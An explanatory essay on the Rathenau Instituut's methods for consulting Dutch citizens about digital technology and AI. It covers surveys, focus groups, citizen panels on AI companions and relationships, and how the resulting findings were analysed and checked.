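# How the Rathenau Instituut consults citizens on digital technology and AI

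## The institute's task and its choice of methods

The Rathenau Instituut is a Dutch public knowledge organisation that studies the social side of science, technology and innovation and shares its findings with parliament, ministries and the general public. It is based in The Hague and is part of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. It has about sixty employees, two-thirds of whom are mainly researchers. It began in 1986 as the Nederlandse Organisatie voor Technologisch Aspectenonderzoek, roughly the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, and is now named after the physicist Gerhart Rathenau. According to the director and the chair of the board in the institute's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), his message was that citizens should join in talking and thinking about the social consequences of technology.

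A ministerial decree sets the Rathenau Instituut's task. The 1994 version, quoted in the institute's self-evaluation for 2000–2005 (Rathenau Instituut, 2006), called on it to contribute to public debate and political judgement on questions, including ethical ones, that arise from science and technology. In 2004 the institute gained a second task, studying how the science system works. The current decree, dated 3 July 2009, covers both tasks, according to the institute's self-evaluation for 2017–2022. Parliament is the institute's main audience, but the institute draws up its own work programme. It aims to spend about 80% of its plannable capacity on that programme and keeps the rest for outside requests and current events. An outside committee reviews the institute every five years. In 1999 such a committee suggested that a stronger focus on debate might loosen the tie with the Academy. The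 government kept the institute there anyway, to protect its independence and standing.

The institute's original work is technology assessment, the study of a technology's social, ethical and legal effects to inform public debate and political decisions. Assessors examine who could benefit from a technology, who bears the risks, which values come under pressure, and which choices lawmakers still have. The 1999 evaluators expressed their ideal in the title of their report, *Niet kiezen, maar verhelderen* ("not choosing but clarifying"). The institute no longer follows that ideal very strictly. In 2025, for instance, it argued for European protection of data about people's brain activity. When such an institute makes recommendations, it matters more whose views it considered at the start.

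### Why citizens as well as experts

Geert Munnichs (2012), in *Technology Assessment*, a lecture for the Dutch engineers' association, explained why the institute did not consult only experts, even though most people know little about a technology that has hardly reached the market. The classic Dutch response to public unease about biotechnology or animal experiments was to set up an expert committee. Such committees concentrate on regulation, above all on whether to grant an application, which leaves little room for wider issues. One of his examples was the gassing of 30 million day-old male chicks. Genetic modification could reduce that number, as could introducing lethal genes through crossbreeding, but a permit procedure cannot settle whether either is acceptable.

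The institute has a further reason to consult citizens on digital technology. *Methodologie bij het rapport 'Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?'* (Rathenau Instituut, 2026), which explains the method of its current citizen dialogues, describes a debate that mostly reacts to existing problems and in which the same parties keep speaking, namely technology companies, a select group of experts and civil-society organisations. The discussion is then mainly about values that underlie the technology itself, such as efficiency and predictability, and much less about authenticity or human contact. The institute's work programme for 2025–2026, *Science, Technology, and Innovation in Society*, emphasises people who are poorly organised and therefore have no lobby.

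Consulting citizens is useful even though parliament already represents them, because elections turn on many subjects at once and a vote for a party reveals almost nothing about what the voter thinks of, say, chatbots that imitate the dead. The worry about citizens' knowledge is harder to dismiss. In Munnichs's experience, participants do not talk nonsense and often weigh matters with some subtlety, but many are forming an opinion for the first time. A first opinion is useful as an early sign of how the public may react, but it is a weaker basis for a law because it may change once people know more.

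### How the repertoire grew

In its early years the institute mostly carried out or commissioned research. The 1999 evaluators found that it was becoming a centre for debate, and over the next few years it tried out festivals, theatre, film, hearings, mock trials and citizen panels combined with public surveys. The institute concluded that outsourcing the underlying research was less than ideal, because staff who speak in a public debate need knowledge of their own. In 2012 Munnichs listed three forms of public research (citizen panel, survey and focus group) and added that there was no standard format, since the form depends on the purpose and the subject.

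The Rathenau Instituut had usually begun projects with a technology and asked what it meant for society. It reported that between 2017 and 2022 it more often began with a social problem. In 2023 it added design sessions and one-to-one conversations about technology, and the multi-year Digital Future Dialogue Programme now relies heavily on citizen panels.

### What each method can and cannot show

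A questionnaire can reach thousands of people, whereas a day-long meeting reaches fewer but lets them talk to each other. The institute's five main methods compare as follows.

| Method | Question it suits | What it cannot show | What it asks of participants | Case and subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | How many people hold a view, and which groups differ | What they would think after hearing others | About a quarter of an hour, alone | Trust in science, 2025: science in general, one item on AI research |
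| Focus group | Which hopes, worries and arguments people have | How common each of them is | Usually two hours, sometimes a day, in a small group | Electronic patient record, before mid-2012: digital technology |
| Citizen panel | What people find desirable once they have reasoned together | What the population at large thinks now | A full day and some willingness to reconsider | Democracy and digitalisation, 2025: digital technology |
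| Design session | What a technology could look like if other values came first | Whether the design would work | Personal experience and imagination | *Inclusief online*, 2025: digital technology |
| Stakeholder dialogue | What organisations know, want and can do | What people without an organisation think | Expertise, and candour about interests | Municipalities, 2017–2022: digital technology |

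The institute's longest-running survey measures trust in science and has been repeated about every three years since 2012. *Vertrouwen in de wetenschap* (Slief, Demirel and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 8,387 people in January 2025. They gave science an average of 7.53 out of 10, up from 7.42 in 2021, while trust in every other institution on the list fell. Opinions also became more divided, a shift that nobody would notice in a group of forty people. The share who gave science a 5 or lower rose from 9.5% to 14.6%, and the share who gave it a 9 or 10 rose from 20.6% to 34.1%.

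Most of this has nothing to do with digital technology. One question was how far people trust research on AI. 44% expressed much or full trust, against 74% for health research and 55% for climate research. This result is nearly two years old and measures opinion about science, so it does not show whether people want an AI system as a teacher, a judge or a friend. The Rathenau Instituut's *Public trust in science*, a web page with figures, gives 37.5% for AI research, but it covers a longer list of themes and more people had no opinion, so the difference is not evidence of a trend.

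The Rathenau Instituut's *Methodologische verantwoording* (2025), the technical annex to its 2025 survey, shows the survey's weak spots. Respondents came from a panel that people choose to join. The polling organisation Kieskompas approached about 25,000 members, and a third of them answered. The correction for non-response gave some answers nearly eight times the normal weight, chiefly those of young, less educated women with a migration background, and others about an eighth of it. The 488 respondents who had cast a blank vote or not voted in 2023 count as 1,823 after weighting. Weighting cannot correct for any difference in opinion between non-voters who join an opinion panel and those who never would. The weighting criteria also changed between 2021 and 2025, which is a reason not to read much into a rise of 0.11.

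Surveys are also poor at explaining why people hold their views. Slief and colleagues found that people who often follow programmes about science trust scientists more, but noted that either could cause the other. Earlier qualitative research, which the institute published in 2021, offers a partial explanation. It found that people with low trust did not so much distrust scientists as know little about science. The survey has still had a political use. The education minister sent parliament a short reflection on it in the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026).

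A focus group is an in-depth interview with about eight people at once, used to explore the reasons for their views directly. It combines set questions, rounds of information and discussion among the participants. One of Munnichs's examples is the electronic patient record, a system for exchanging medical data, which five groups of eight discussed for two hours each. Participants largely shared the same arguments. They saw better data exchange as a benefit, worried about security and privacy, and thought control by the patient needed attention. Yet some supported the system and others opposed it. Munnichs thought this more interesting than the percentages for and against, which is surely right with only forty people. He used the finding to tell politicians that such widely shared worries need a place in debate and policy.

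The format varies in group size and length. Two groups of nine spent six hours on the electronic child record and on customer profiles online, and consulted experts. The discussions about chicks (five groups of eight, two hours) and climate (ten groups of ten, eight hours, part of an exercise in 45 countries) illustrate only the method, since neither concerned digital technology. Longer sessions leave more time for information, though Munnichs admitted that it remains hard to know what participants pick up. The results also depend on who came, how balanced the briefing was and how the group got on. Giving two sets of groups different briefing material and comparing their worries would be a fair test of the briefing's influence.

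In 2023 the institute worked with Waag Futurelab, Designathon Works and NewTechKids on a way for teachers and librarians to talk with people about technology. The grant came from ClickNL, according to Waag Futurelab's project page, *technological citizenship*. The first version had ten statements for discussion, the researchers explain in the Rathenau Instituut's *Wat betekent tech voor jou?* (2025). They tried it at a secondary school in Amsterdam, in 21 practice talks with pupils in groups of two or three. Because pupils held back in front of classmates, the researchers switched to one-to-one conversations and held eight of them, each lasting at most 45 minutes.

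In the revised method, a pupil scores seven statements from 1 to 10, for example on how easily they can stop using technology when it gets in the way of their goals, and then explains each score with examples from their own life. The interviewer brings up "technological citizenship", the ability to use a technology's opportunities and cope with its risks, only at the end. When the researchers published, they had not yet tried out their last changes, including this closing step. Most pupils talked about phones and social media. One thought that things were going the wrong way with AI and that "we can't do anything about it". Eight conversations are too few to show how common that feeling is, although Waag Futurelab also described a sense of powerlessness. The method is as much a teaching aid as a form of consultation, and a drawback of its one-to-one conversations is that participants don't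 hear what other citizens think.

A citizen panel is meant to let citizens hear one another. For this purpose, the institute currently holds one-day structured dialogues, each with about 48 people of varied backgrounds and views. On 29 November 2025, for example, fifty people from Friesland and Flevoland met in Lemmer to talk about the future of democracy and how digitalisation might help or hinder it. The institute offers the insights from these dialogues to ministries and parliament. Earlier, in 2020, the institute and Radboud University organised the Dutch part of We, the Internet, a worldwide citizen dialogue whose subjects included digital identity and the future of AI.

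Not everyone can spare a whole day, so the institute also holds short local sessions. A deeper difficulty is that a panel's two purposes conflict a little. The Rathenau Instituut states openly that a panel should both strengthen the participants' own judgement and serve as research. After a day of information and argument, however, the participants no longer resemble the people who stayed at home, even if they did in the morning. A panel gives lawmakers a useful idea of where people may end up when they have time to think, but it would be a mistake to read it as a poll.

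In a design session, participants go further and work out how a technology could be different. For *Inclusief online*, Nieuwenhuizen, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2025) used this method with a group of Dutch LGBTQI+ people, who meet a disproportionate amount of hate online and also gain a great deal from places where they can be themselves. The researchers reasoned that because this group has so much at stake, its experience could teach designers something about online environments for everybody. The Rathenau Instituut's *Q&A ontwerpsessie 28 juni* (2023) covers one such session, which the design collective idiotēs guided and the SIDN Fonds helped pay for. The researchers also studied more than 130 publications and spoke to thirty experts, according to *Inclusive online*, a notice from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies.

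This led to five conditions for an inclusive online environment: room for self-expression, room for connection, safety and privacy, control and autonomy, and inclusive content moderation. It also led to two "speculative prototypes", which the Rathenau Instituut's *Inclusive online (summary)* (2025) illustrates with phone screens. In one, users choose who sees a post, get a warning if it unexpectedly goes viral, and can then remove it or hide it from particular groups. In the other, someone whose post is under review can track the procedure step by step, like a parcel, and make a video call to a moderator.

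The 2023 plan had promised a prototype of an inclusive online environment. Phone screens make the idea easy to grasp, but they do not show whether a platform with millions of users could afford the video calls. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues also hold that the five conditions matter to everyone. This is plausible, but sessions with one group cannot establish it; a survey or sessions with other groups could test it. Within weeks, the Rathenau Instituut drew on the findings in *Digitale inclusie* (2025), a short paper for members of parliament.

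The researchers also interviewed TikTok, Tinder and Instagram for the same study. Here, consulting users overlaps with stakeholder dialogue, which means talking with organisations that have an interest in the matter or will have to act on it. Users can describe what goes wrong on a platform, but its employees are better placed to explain why it works as it does. Because these were interviews, the companies did not have to answer their users face to face.

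The stakeholders also include municipalities. At the request of their national association, the Rathenau Instituut wrote an explanation of the digital transition for local administrators between 2017 and 2022, to help them use digital innovations with public values in mind. When future readers request a study, somebody is more likely to use the result, and the research question reflects what those readers already wanted to know. Since late 2025, most of the institute's programmes have also had a sounding-board group, which is chaired by a board member and includes "critical friends" from society. All these arrangements help the institute understand what is feasible, but they do little to include people who don't represent an organisation, so the institute has to seek those people out.

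## Recruiting participants and running the sessions

The institute now looks for participants in its discussions of digital technology through the Digital Future Dialogue Programme, which it runs at the interior ministry's request. The programme's themes are personal relationships, democracy and the living environment. Researchers hold sessions in four provinces for each theme, so they will have visited all twelve by the end. The citizen panels give people the most room to reflect together on each other's views, while the local sessions mainly bring more perspectives into the discussion. In the EPTA project notice *Multi-year dialogue programme on the digital society*, the institute promised to pay particular attention to people whom the risks of digitalisation may affect most, such as minors, the elderly, patients and the less literate.

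The themes are parts of life rather than technologies. The Rathenau Instituut reasons that digital technologies increasingly merge, so they are hard to discuss one by one, and that people don't always see at once what a new technology has to do with them, whereas friendship and death mean something to everyone. The researchers split the first theme into four subjects: love and intimacy, friendship, family and households, and death and farewell. They look ten to fifteen years ahead, near enough for politicians to prepare for something definite. The institute published the results in June 2026 in *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* (roughly, "How many pixels is a hug?").

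### Recruiting the panels

The research firm Motivaction recruited participants for both panels on relationships from its own pool and, where that fell short, through social media. Candidates filled in a questionnaire, which the Rathenau Instituut has published. The first questions cover gender, age, education, place of residence, marital status, sexual orientation, origin, religion and the party the candidate last voted for. The next questions cover whether candidates have the devices and connection they need, how easily they learn new digital skills, how curious they are about new technology, whether it has improved their relationships, and how many hours a day they spend online.

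For the last question, candidates chose which of four statements about the future they thought most likely. The institute based each statement on one of four recurring pictures of the future that Jim Dator, a professor of futures studies at the University of Hawaii, and his students found by analysing thousands of texts: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. In the first statement, technology keeps improving our lives and relationships. In the second, we become so dependent on it that we run into problems such as extreme loneliness. In the third, there are strict rules for digital technology, and in the fourth, relationships change completely.

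The institute added these questions because people with different backgrounds may still hold the same opinions. A student, a farmer and a retired nurse, for example, will have little to discuss if all three expect technology to keep improving life. Since the programme exists to collect perspectives, selecting for them directly makes sense. The question about the future does this only roughly, because it covers what people expect and not what they want. Two people who both foresee strict rules may disagree completely about whether such rules are desirable. The growth and collapse statements also include a judgement, so a candidate who expects rapid growth but dislikes it has no obvious answer to choose.

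Self-selection is harder to deal with. In NPO Radio 1's *Burgerberaden* (2026), an item about citizens' assemblies, the researcher Jelle Turkenburg argued that citizen participation attracts people who are already politically engaged. Turkenburg was speaking generally, and a firm that picks from a pool has an advantage over an open invitation because it can turn some enthusiasts away. But Motivaction could only choose among people who had joined its pool or responded on social media, and who were willing to give up a Saturday. People who dislike questionnaires, work at weekends or rarely go online were probably scarce from the start. The questionnaire covers people's vote but not their interest in politics, so the selectors could not correct for the effect Turkenburg describes. A question on political interest, copied from a national survey, would show how far a panel differs from the population.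 The institute's account of the method contains no breakdown of the people who attended, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge how well the selection worked.

### A panel day, step by step

The first panel met in Groningen on 2 November 2024, with residents of Groningen and Drenthe. The second met in Rotterdam on 1 February 2025, with residents of South Holland and Zeeland. Each had 48 participants at six tables of eight, and the organisers mixed backgrounds at every table as far as they could. A member of the institute's staff guided the conversation at each table, and a chair led the day. The report appeared nineteen months after the Groningen panel and sixteen months after the Rotterdam one. AI changes quickly, so participants' impressions of chatbots have probably dated more than their ideas of what makes a good friend.

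The eight people at one table, which would discuss death and farewell in the afternoon, spent the morning on values and did not discuss technology. Each person first picked values from a list or added their own. They then formed pairs, and for each of the four subjects, each pair agreed on at most four core values and wrote them on a card.

The Rathenau Instituut started this way to make the conversation easy to join and to counter technological determinism, the idea that technology is an outside force that shapes society whatever people do. People who start with a new device tend to react to what it can do, but if they have just written down what matters at a funeral, they can ask whether the device helps with that. The list was meant to help people who find it hard to put their intuitions into words. However, it came from the institute's own research on public values, so the institute supplied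 some of the words participants used in their answers. Counting how many of the final values participants had added themselves would give some idea of how strongly the list guided them.

During the break, the facilitators collected the cards from all tables and transferred the values to the values compass. They placed the most frequently named ones at the four compass points and the others further out. They then used the compass to guide and structure the discussion for the rest of the day. This was somewhat at odds with the aim of broadening the discussion, because it gave the most prominence to popular values when the discussion was also meant to bring out unusual ones. The rarer values remained visible, but it was up to the facilitator to return to them.

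Next, participants visited a small technology exhibition in pairs, with a sheet of questions to discuss on the way. Everyone saw two general stands, a tablet with an explanation of AI and a video about immersive technology. From this point on, each table concentrated on a single subject, and each subject had its own stands, including a video in which an expert raised ethical questions. The main exhibits were these:

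| Subject | Existing technology and real experiences | Fiction and speculation |
|---|---|---|
| Love and intimacy | A phone with a chatbot that gives relationship advice; sex education in augmented reality (Groningen only) | A clip from *Her*, a film about a man in love with an operating system; a timeline of dating that runs on into possible futures; a made-up catalogue of intimacy products (Rotterdam only) |
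| Friendship | Advertising for Friend, a pendant sold as an AI companion; stories of Dutch people with digital friends on the app Replika; a timeline of how friends communicate | A clip from "Nosedive", an episode of the series *Black Mirror* in which people rate each other |
| Family and households | A news item on a concert with holograms; a board about digital technology in care, including care by relatives | A clip from "Arkangel", a *Black Mirror* episode about parental surveillance; invented technology with a place in the family (Rotterdam only) |
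| Death and farewell | A clip from the documentary *Deepfake Therapy*; HereAfter AI, a service with which people can prepare a simulation of themselves | A poster for an invented company that uploads brains so that customers can live on |

Some stands had activities for visitors. The one about digital legacies had a broken phone and a form where visitors could fill in what data they would share after their death, and with whom. In Groningen, visitors to the family stands could design the household help they would like.

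The institute used exhibits instead of an expert lecture because it wanted its staff to remain facilitators and not become the people with the answers. The researchers also hoped that fictional exhibits would prevent participants who understood the technology from dominating the conversation, since nobody is an expert on a product that does not exist. They modelled some of the exhibits on "techno-moral vignettes", short scenarios in which a technology and people's moral views change together. Two clips from *Black Mirror*, a series with a rather dark view of technology, may have influenced what participants thought afterwards. The organisers also replaced two exhibits between Groningen and Rotterdam, so the two panels did not respond to exactly the same material.

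Back at the table, with the compass in front of them, the eight participants discussed whether any of the morning's values had become more or less important, and why. The facilitator also asked whether new values had come up and whether people disagreed. Someone who had put remembrance first in the morning might, after seeing how a grief bot works, decide that being able to let go matters more. This re-weighing connects the first two parts of the day and reveals shifts that a single round of opinions would miss. It is also the part of the day closest to deliberation, because people have to give reasons to others who saw the same exhibits.

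The last part began with a short "future lab", which the institute developed with Loes Damhof, who holds a UNESCO chair in futures literacy. Participants described what they thought digital society would look like in 2070 and what they wanted it to look like. The two answers often differ, which makes people aware of their assumptions. To stretch those assumptions further, the facilitators then presented another scenario set in 2070 and asked what thoughts and feelings it aroused. Participants wrote their responses on beer mats and hung them on a wall. The year 2070 is far beyond the programme's own horizon, and was presumably chosen because people cannot simply extend the present that far.

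The closing conversation returned to the next ten to fifteen years. Participants discussed what death and farewell would look like in an ideal world, which opportunities and risks they saw, what conditions they would set, and what citizens, companies and the government should each do about it. Asking who should do what makes the day useful for policy, because a minister can do little with a wish without knowing who is expected to act. During the conversation, an artist drew the table's ideal future, including the participants' worries. Before leaving, participants filled in an evaluation card.

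This part of the day was only partly successful. The Rathenau Instituut reports that participants found it difficult to describe a future they wanted and mostly described ones they did not want. Many worried about the current direction and felt it was inevitable, and some spoke of losing control over the future. The organisers had designed the day to weaken this feeling. Perhaps an afternoon is too short for that, or perhaps the feeling accurately reflects how little influence most people have on technology companies. A longer future lab with more cheerful exhibits would help distinguish these explanations.

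### The local sessions

For the local sessions, the institute worked with organisations that people already knew. These included secondary schools, a church community, a network for digital inclusion and Teatime, a project in which older migrant women learn digital skills. It also worked with LFB, an interest group for people with a mild intellectual disability, which has meeting places called STERKplaatsen. The EPTA notice also mentions patients, but the institute does not list them among its partners.

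The partner organisations invited the participants, and the Rathenau Instituut states that it did not select for representativeness. This is defensible for sessions meant to add missing perspectives. But recruiting this way still left people who belong to no school, club or church hard to reach, and it allowed a partner to invite its most talkative members.

Each session dealt with one of the four subjects and followed a shortened version of the panel day. It opened with statements such as "I'd quite like a robot as a housemate". In some sessions, participants stood on either side of a line to show whether they agreed, and the facilitator asked two or three of them to explain. They then discussed what they valued, using picture cards to help people who might struggle to talk about a list of abstract nouns. Videos usually replaced the exhibition. After the re-weighing, most groups made a collage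 or poster of a future they would like, and everyone wrote a wish for the future on a postcard. The depth of the discussion depended on the group and the time available. Afterwards, the researchers asked their contact person whether the material had been understandable and whether participants had really exchanged reasons, and used the answers to plan the next session.

The line exercise is a lively opening, but it may not suit every classroom. Pupils show their opinion publicly by standing on one side of the room, and those in the institute's earlier Amsterdam talks had held back in front of classmates. Pupils wrote the postcards and sticky notes individually, which gave them some protection from peer pressure. Comparing these with the positions pupils took on the line would show whether the group had influenced anyone.

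The Rathenau Instituut reports that language remained a barrier at a session in a Rotterdam community centre, despite the researchers' preparation. The participants were a group of women with a migration background who meet there every week for tea and a walk. The researchers had translated the value cards into Turkish and asked someone with a Turkish background to write a story about family and households, which they planned to read aloud. Several women acted as interpreters, as the contact person had predicted, and many conversations went on at once. One of the bilingual women eventually called for silence and told the researchers that digitalisation made life far too complicated for these women, some of whom could not read.

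The translated cards were of no use to participants who could not read, and the story turned out to be in Dutch, so the researchers translated it online on the spot. At some tables, it helped that participants and facilitators could show each other photos of relatives on their phones. One older woman said with a smile that she often talked to friends and family in Turkey until one in the morning. The session clearly brought in experiences that a panel would have missed, but its weakness is that the researchers heard many of them through volunteers who were also participants and had opinions of their own. A professional interpreter and a recorded story in Turkish would have helped more than the cards.

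The number of local participants is unclear. The text of the institute's report gives fourteen sessions and about 130 people. The report's map has eleven local entries, or fourteen if each school class counts separately, and its headcounts add up to 194, including 133 school pupils. That total excludes a session on the Grote Markt in Groningen, for which the map gives no number. If the map is right, more than two-thirds of the local participants were pupils, while the three sessions at STERKplaatsen had 21 participants between them and a library session had three. The institute would then have broadened participation largely by adding teenagers, who are relevant to a discussion of AI companions but are only one of the groups it wanted to reach.

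The institute also reached people who had not signed up to take part. According to Forum Groningen's event page *Verbonden in de digitale toekomst*, visitors to the Let's Gro festival could try a digital doorbell and consider what they would do if it showed their housemates secretly having a party. They could add ideas to a "dream wall", or enter a booth to judge a new product and record a message that they would receive three years later. A walk-in exhibition like this requires very little of visitors, but it also leaves them less time to discuss their views with each other.

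### The second theme: democracy

In 2025 the Rathenau Instituut held two citizen panels on digitalisation and democracy, one for North Holland and Utrecht and one in Lemmer in November for Friesland and Flevoland. The institute's questions for this theme include whether a digital judge would be desirable and how people can avoid getting stuck in their own bubble. The second question again leads to one about responsibility, here the responsibility of people's immediate surroundings, the media, large technology companies and the government. Democracy is further from most people's daily lives than friendship, so it is a harder test of whether the method can keep a conversation easy to join.

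The researchers evaluate every session and planned to use the lessons from the first theme to improve the method for the next two. The Rathenau Instituut has promised to describe the changes when it reports on democracy, so they are not yet public. Changing the method is sensible, but it makes the themes harder to compare. If people turn out to be more hopeful about digital democracy than about digital friendship, the reason may be the subject or the new format.

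The June 2026 report lists the results on democracy and on the living environment as still to come, and no separate report on democracy seems to have appeared by early December. Other sources give glimpses of the findings. The project leader, Willemine Willems, spoke of "a lot of discomfort and resistance" when discussing the dialogues in *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* (van Trigt, 2026). The announcement of PublicSpaces' live podcast *What do citizens want from the public debate?* mentions conversations in which the institute asked citizens about the public debate of the future, but does not identify them as the democracy panels.

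The remaining timetable is uncertain. The first EPTA notice describes a four-year programme but dates it from February 2024 to February 2027, while a second, *Digital Society Dialogue Program*, gives May 2024 to May 2027. Either end date would leave the institute only a few months to publish the results on democracy, complete the living environment theme in the four remaining provinces (Overijssel, Gelderland, North Brabant and Limburg) and write the programme's closing synthesis.

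## Turning the discussions into findings

After a panel day, the researchers had several records of what people had said. Participants had written down their thoughts at various points. The artists had drawn the re-weighing and the conversation about the future, and straight afterwards they made voice recordings explaining their posters. Each facilitator wrote a report on their table's discussion directly after the panel. For the local sessions, the facilitators worked from their notes and added photos of the values compass and the sticky notes.

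The Rathenau Instituut's method paper doesn't mention transcripts or sound recordings of the conversations. People may well talk more freely about love and death without a recorder, but a facilitator had to both lead a discussion among eight people and remember it, and a hesitant objection is easier to forget than a witty one. The report on the findings quotes many remarks. Some come from postcards and other written notes, but readers often can't tell these from remarks that a facilitator reconstructed. Without recordings, nobody can go back to find out whose argument changed somebody's mind, which is unfortunate in a project built around deliberation.

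Two Rathenau Instituut publications about the dialogues seem to disagree on where a participant made a remark. Several local groups watched a video in which a man gives a robotic toy seal called Paro to his wife, who has dementia. The seal keeps her company while he empties the dishwasher. One participant found this acceptable if he did it out of love and it really helped his wife. The report places her remark in a Rotterdam community centre, while *KLIK* (2026), a magazine for the general public, places what looks like the same remark in a Rotterdam library. The location hardly matters, but without a recording, outsiders could not settle a disagreement about the words either.

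### Three rounds of analysis

*How Many Pixels Does a Hug Have?* (English title; Willems, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) has five authors, four of whom did the analysis. They combined the material from the panels and the local sessions because they wanted as many perspectives as possible, not a measure of how strongly each group held them. After each round, they discussed the result with members of the programme's advisory committee, colleagues or both, and used the comments in the next round.

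They first sorted the material by subject (love, friendship, family and death), copying insights by hand onto digital sticky notes on an online whiteboard. Within each subject they grouped the notes by research question: which values people named and where these clashed, how technology could support or undermine them, what future people wanted, and who should do what. This produced an overview of the values, worries and dilemmas that came up most, but with a lot of repetition, because many came up under every subject.

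In the second round, the researchers therefore grouped the values by stage of the day instead of by subject. The first cluster contained values that people had named at the start, before technology came up, the second contained values that grew stronger after the exhibition or the videos, and the third contained values that emerged only when people discussed digitalisation. There was no cluster for values that had grown weaker, although the facilitators had asked about those too. If someone saw a useful device and decided that privacy mattered a little less than they had thought, that change did not obviously belong in any of the three clusters.

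In the third round, the researchers went back to their notes to find out what the values meant to people in practice. They looked for the situations in which each value had come up, such as a reaction to an exhibit, a story from someone's life or an answer to a facilitator's follow-up question. This was probably the most useful round, because "authenticity" on a sticky note can mean almost anything, but a participant's meaning is quite clear when they say they would feel replaceable if a best friend used a digital friend. With the situations added, the researchers could distinguish the roles that technology plays in people's social lives, and they arranged the findings by role.

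The institute deserves credit for describing a first attempt that did not work. The final arrangement is still the researchers' own, since they did not ask participants to sort technologies in this way. The method paper describes discussions of the results but no independent second coding. If a colleague who had attended none of the sessions sorted the same notes into similar categories, this would be good evidence that the categories come from the material and not from the researchers' expectations.

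### Checking the text

The researchers then did a member check. Four panel members, two secondary-school teachers and three contact people from partner organisations, who had attended the sessions, read and commented on the findings. The researchers asked them whether they recognised the statements and descriptions from their own session and whether anything important was missing, and changed the text where necessary.

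This is a sensible way to catch misquotations and omissions, but nine readers are not many. The four panel members were about 4% of the people who attended the panels. No pupils took part, although they were probably the largest group in the local sessions, and a teacher may not notice when a fourteen-year-old's remark has been made to sound more adult. Participants who know only their own table's discussion also can't judge whether the researchers gave it the right weight relative to the others. The Rathenau Instituut does not explain how it chose the nine or what it changed after their comments. A short list of the changes would show how much the check achieved.

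Seven experts from the advisory committee and the institute also read the draft report. A member of the institute's board chairs the committee, whose other members include Loes Damhof, who helped develop the future lab, and an official from the interior ministry, which had requested the programme. These readers know the subject well, but some had contributed to the work they were reviewing.

### The findings in three categories

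The first category is technology between people, such as video calls, dating sites and location sharing. Participants mostly welcomed it. Some hoped that, once they were no longer mobile, friends could visit them as holograms. Others thought video calling was good enough, and most still preferred meeting in person. One participant with a mild intellectual disability had found a girlfriend through a dating site for people with similar disabilities, after encountering insults like "elephant" on an ordinary site. Opinions on location sharing were more divided. A mother liked to see that her daughter was safely on her way home, but a pupil had felt left out when she saw that her three best friends were together without her. Participants also wondered how they would know whether they were really talking to a friend as digital imitations improve.

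The second category is machines that help people in their relationships with other people. Pupils watched a news item about a 20-year-old woman with autism who practises reading emotions in virtual reality while a therapist sits nearby with a laptop. One pupil immediately asked why the man with the laptop didn't teach her himself. Participants also came up with their own uses, such as a chatbot that listens in at the kitchen table and gives a couple honest advice. The people who thought of it soon wondered whether it would drive the couple further apart. Participants would accept a chatbot as a therapist only temporarily and alongside a human professional, and they worried about what a company might do with such intimate information.

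The third category is relationships with a machine as an end in themselves, and participants objected to these most strongly. One pupil said the advertisement for the talking pendant Friend was sad, and another participant asked whether a digital lover was a partner or a product. Participants often thought at first that an AI companion might suit lonely people, though not themselves. After more discussion, they came to think that it would treat only the symptoms of loneliness and make it worse in the long run. However, one participant would try an AI friend if having one became normal, and some pointed out that relationships between people aren't always equal either.

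A day of discussion can't test the prediction that AI companions make lonely people lonelier. Participants seem to have realised this, since they asked for more research into the long-term effects. Their objection that a machine only simulates feelings is different, because it concerns what they want from a friend, and they are the best source on that.

The same product can support relationships or replace them, and grief bots appear in both categories. The first marketing campaign for the Friend pendant presented it as a companion that advised users on their dealings with other people. The video that the institute used presented it only as a friend who was always there. If participants had seen the earlier campaign, they might have discussed the pendant as a form of support and judged it less harshly.

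### The friendship example

The re-weighing was most revealing for friendship. When participants discussed what they valued in friends, without reference to technology, they often chose harmony and empathy. A designer who saw only those cards might conclude that they would love a chatbot that is always kind and never argues.

At the exhibition, the panel members then imagined being friends with a chatbot. Those who had chosen harmony and empathy still thought it could be pleasant at times to talk to "someone" who listens without judging. But they found the chatbot's empathy exaggerated and argued that a machine without feelings can't empathize. They explained that people in harmony can disagree, speak plainly and contradict each other while still respecting each other, and they considered this friction part of friendship.

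Something similar happened at a secondary school, where pupils watched a clip about My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat. When the user asked whether it was a friend, it said of course it was, and it enthusiastically agreed to meet up. One pupil found it strange that the bot acted as if it were real, because it ought to know what it was.

The panel members may have changed their values, but it seems more likely that they discovered what they had meant by harmony all along, since they kept the word and explained it better. Either way, the morning's list alone would have been misleading, which is a strong argument for having people return to their values after seeing what a technology does. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had published how many people chose harmony and how many of them later qualified it.

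The example also contains several objections that call for different responses. If the problem is that chatbots agree too readily, developers could build ones that disagree, like the honest relationship adviser that panel members had imagined. In *KLIK*, a 56-year-old woman with long covid, who depends heavily on digital contact, would want an AI friend to tell her off lovingly now and then. If the problem is the company behind the chatbot, a public or non-profit provider might help. But no redesign would satisfy someone who thinks friendship requires two beings with feelings and experiences of their own. The report covers all these objections but does not show which mattered most to participants.

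### A range of views, without numbers

The Rathenau Instituut states that its findings show the range of views, not how many participants held them, and that it mentions when a view was widely shared. This suits a project that partly selected people for their differences, but readers could still misread the findings. For example, the report describes a woman who consults ChatGPT when her relationship is difficult, because she has few people to talk to about it. She appears to be the woman *KLIK* calls Sanne, a pseudonym, who was one of six people with an intellectual disability at a session in Rotterdam. Most of the group reacted negatively to a video about asking a chatbot for such advice, and one called it dangerous that people simply believe what ChatGPT tells them. Sanne told a researcher about her own experience after the session.

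The report includes her story without mentioning that most of her group disapproved. Her view belongs in the report even if few people share it. She also found that ChatGPT used difficult words and gave answers so long that she lost interest halfway, which is useful for anyone who wants such tools to work for everyone. But the amount of space the report gives an opinion doesn't show how popular it was.

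The institute could easily have published counts showing what was common among the 96 panel members. About 48 pairs filled in four cards each, for a total of about 190 cards and up to about 770 choices, and the facilitators had already identified the most common values for the compass.

Participants' difficulty in describing a desirable future also affects the findings. One research question was how people would like digitalisation to contribute to their relationships, but participants described what they want to avoid much more fully. In an interview in *KLIK*, Damhof suggests starting from fears, because they show people what they already value. Someone who dreads a world with only AI therapists, for example, could start by asking what makes contact with people valuable. The researchers do something similar when they link values to situations. This works well for identifying values but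 less well for identifying plans, because someone who dreads frictionless friendship might want to ban AI companions, restrict their sale or teach children how to handle them.

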